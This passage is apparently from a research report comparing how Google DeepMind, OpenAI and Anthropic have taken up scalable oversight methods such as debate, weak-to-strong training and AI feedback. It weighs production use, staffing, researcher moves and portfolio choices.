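Limited evidence suggests that debate is not used in production. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported no documented production use of scalable oversight protocols. When Shah and Farquhar describe safety research that has reached production at Google, they mention classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect misuse and systems that monitor AI agents used inside the company, but they describe debate only as research.

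Labs may also use methods they have not written about. In a 2024 discussion with readers, Shah and colleagues said that Google DeepMind rarely publishes its practical safety work because most of it applies existing techniques. A company could be using a simple critic in training without announcing it, but full debate training would be a larger change and perhaps harder to keep out of technical reports.

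The clearest evidence on weak-to-strong methods is Anthropic's trial on Claude Sonnet 4, which produced a gain too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic was willing to test the method with its production tools, but nothing in the trial indicates that the company adopted it.

### How many people work on each method

None of the three labs has published staff numbers by method. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 2 to 20 full-time researchers do weak-to-strong work across the whole field. The people and papers it lists come mostly from universities and other organizations, so the estimate is of very little use for judging how many people work on the subject at OpenAI or Anthropic.

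In 2024, Google DeepMind staff said the AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety teams had between 30 and 50 people combined, depending on where one drew the boundaries. The teams had grown by 39% the year before and by another 37% so far that year. The staff described scalable oversight as one of several subteams, along with mechanistic interpretability, so only some of those people can have been working on debate.

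Author counts are a poor measure of the effort behind a paper, because some authors may have spent a year on it and others a few weeks, and the list leaves out engineers whose tools made the experiment possible. The debate-training paper has eleven authors, OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper has twelve and Anthropic's has five. The count is an even worse measure for the Anthropic study, where AI agents did much of the work.

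### Outside collaborators

If outside collaborators had chosen the topics, most work on another lab's method would probably come from universities or fellows and use small or borrowed models, and the lab's own plans would barely mention it. The study by Khan and colleagues partly fits this pattern, since most of its authors were from outside the lab and it used borrowed models.

The fellowship does not explain Anthropic's experiments with Claude 2. A staff member trained one of the company's own models to pursue an agenda that Bowman and Lanham had helped write, and *Core Views* had already named debate as a research topic. The fellowship does not explain the 2026 weak-to-strong study either. Two of its five authors had worked on the original OpenAI paper, so the interest in the problem could easily have come from them.

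Outside collaborators have probably increased the number of papers with a lab's name on them more than they have changed what the lab's own staff study. Any such change should be visible at Google DeepMind, whose safety team advised more than seventy pieces of outside work in two years. But staff carried out its main debate experiments and the study of AI feedback by Lee and colleagues.

### Movement of people

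Researchers' moves between labs explain the timing of several projects. Google DeepMind published new theory on debate while Irving worked there, and Anthropic took up weak-to-strong research after Burns, Kirchner and Leike arrived. These moves also help explain why OpenAI has published little on debate since 2020. However, the problem of obfuscated arguments and the weakness of early models could have discouraged that work even if everyone had stayed.

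A new arrival may bring a method to a lab, but other people have to find it useful enough to continue after its main advocate leaves. Google DeepMind ran its largest debate experiment after Irving had left, and none of the three people who proposed debate was an author of the resulting paper. Recursive reward modelling, which Leike worked on at DeepMind, may have faded after he left. *Human-AI Complementarity* still listed it in 2025 among techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks.

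Google and OpenAI both adopted AI feedback after Anthropic published the idea, and they could learn what they needed from the paper. No known move by a researcher between the labs explains its spread.

### Baselines and test problems

A lab might also use another lab's method only to evaluate something else, in which case it would likely put little effort into improving the method and drop it after the comparison. Anthropic's weak-to-strong study nearly fits this pattern, since it was mainly a test of automated research and its August follow-up moved on to other problems. But Anthropic also had a use for a general solution, so it had reason to care about the method as well as whether Claude could improve it.

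In their debate paper, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind use training on an AI judge alone as the baseline that debate has to beat. They also hope to improve this practice, because they think it could become "a dominant paradigm" for tasks without known answers.

Anthropic trained Claude 2 to debate in order to find out whether debate was ready for further research. It was not promoting a competing oversight method in that experiment, so the need for a baseline cannot explain why it studied debate.

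### Deliberate diversification

A lab that diversified on purpose should name several methods in advance, say what it wants from each, and move effort between them as results come in. Anthropic meets part of this standard. It named debate as a research topic months before it reported the Claude 2 results, and it said it would reallocate resources. But it has not publicly explained what happened to debate after 2023. The company may have weighed the evidence and chosen other methods, or the people involved may have turned to other work.

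Google DeepMind's interpretability team documented such a decision when it moved away from sparse autoencoders. The lab spreads its safety work across oversight, monitoring, interpretability and other areas, much like the portfolio in Anthropic's *Core Views*. Within oversight, however, it concentrates on debate, which takes most of the Amplified Oversight team's effort.

OpenAI's record is the hardest to interpret, because its papers could have come from a planned portfolio or from several teams that each followed their own interests. It has worked on debate, critics, prover-verifier games, weak-to-strong generalization and rule-based AI feedback, the widest range of the three labs. Its 2022 plan allowed for several of these methods. But many of the people behind that work have left, and OpenAI does not explain in its current principles how the projects relate to one another.

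All three labs have taken up AI feedback more fully than any other method, perhaps because AI labels are much cheaper than human ones. A company that trains chatbots would probably have adopted the method for that saving even if it had no interest in supervising superhuman systems. Debate and weak-to-strong training do not yet offer a comparable saving, so a lab's decision to work on them is better evidence of its views on safety.
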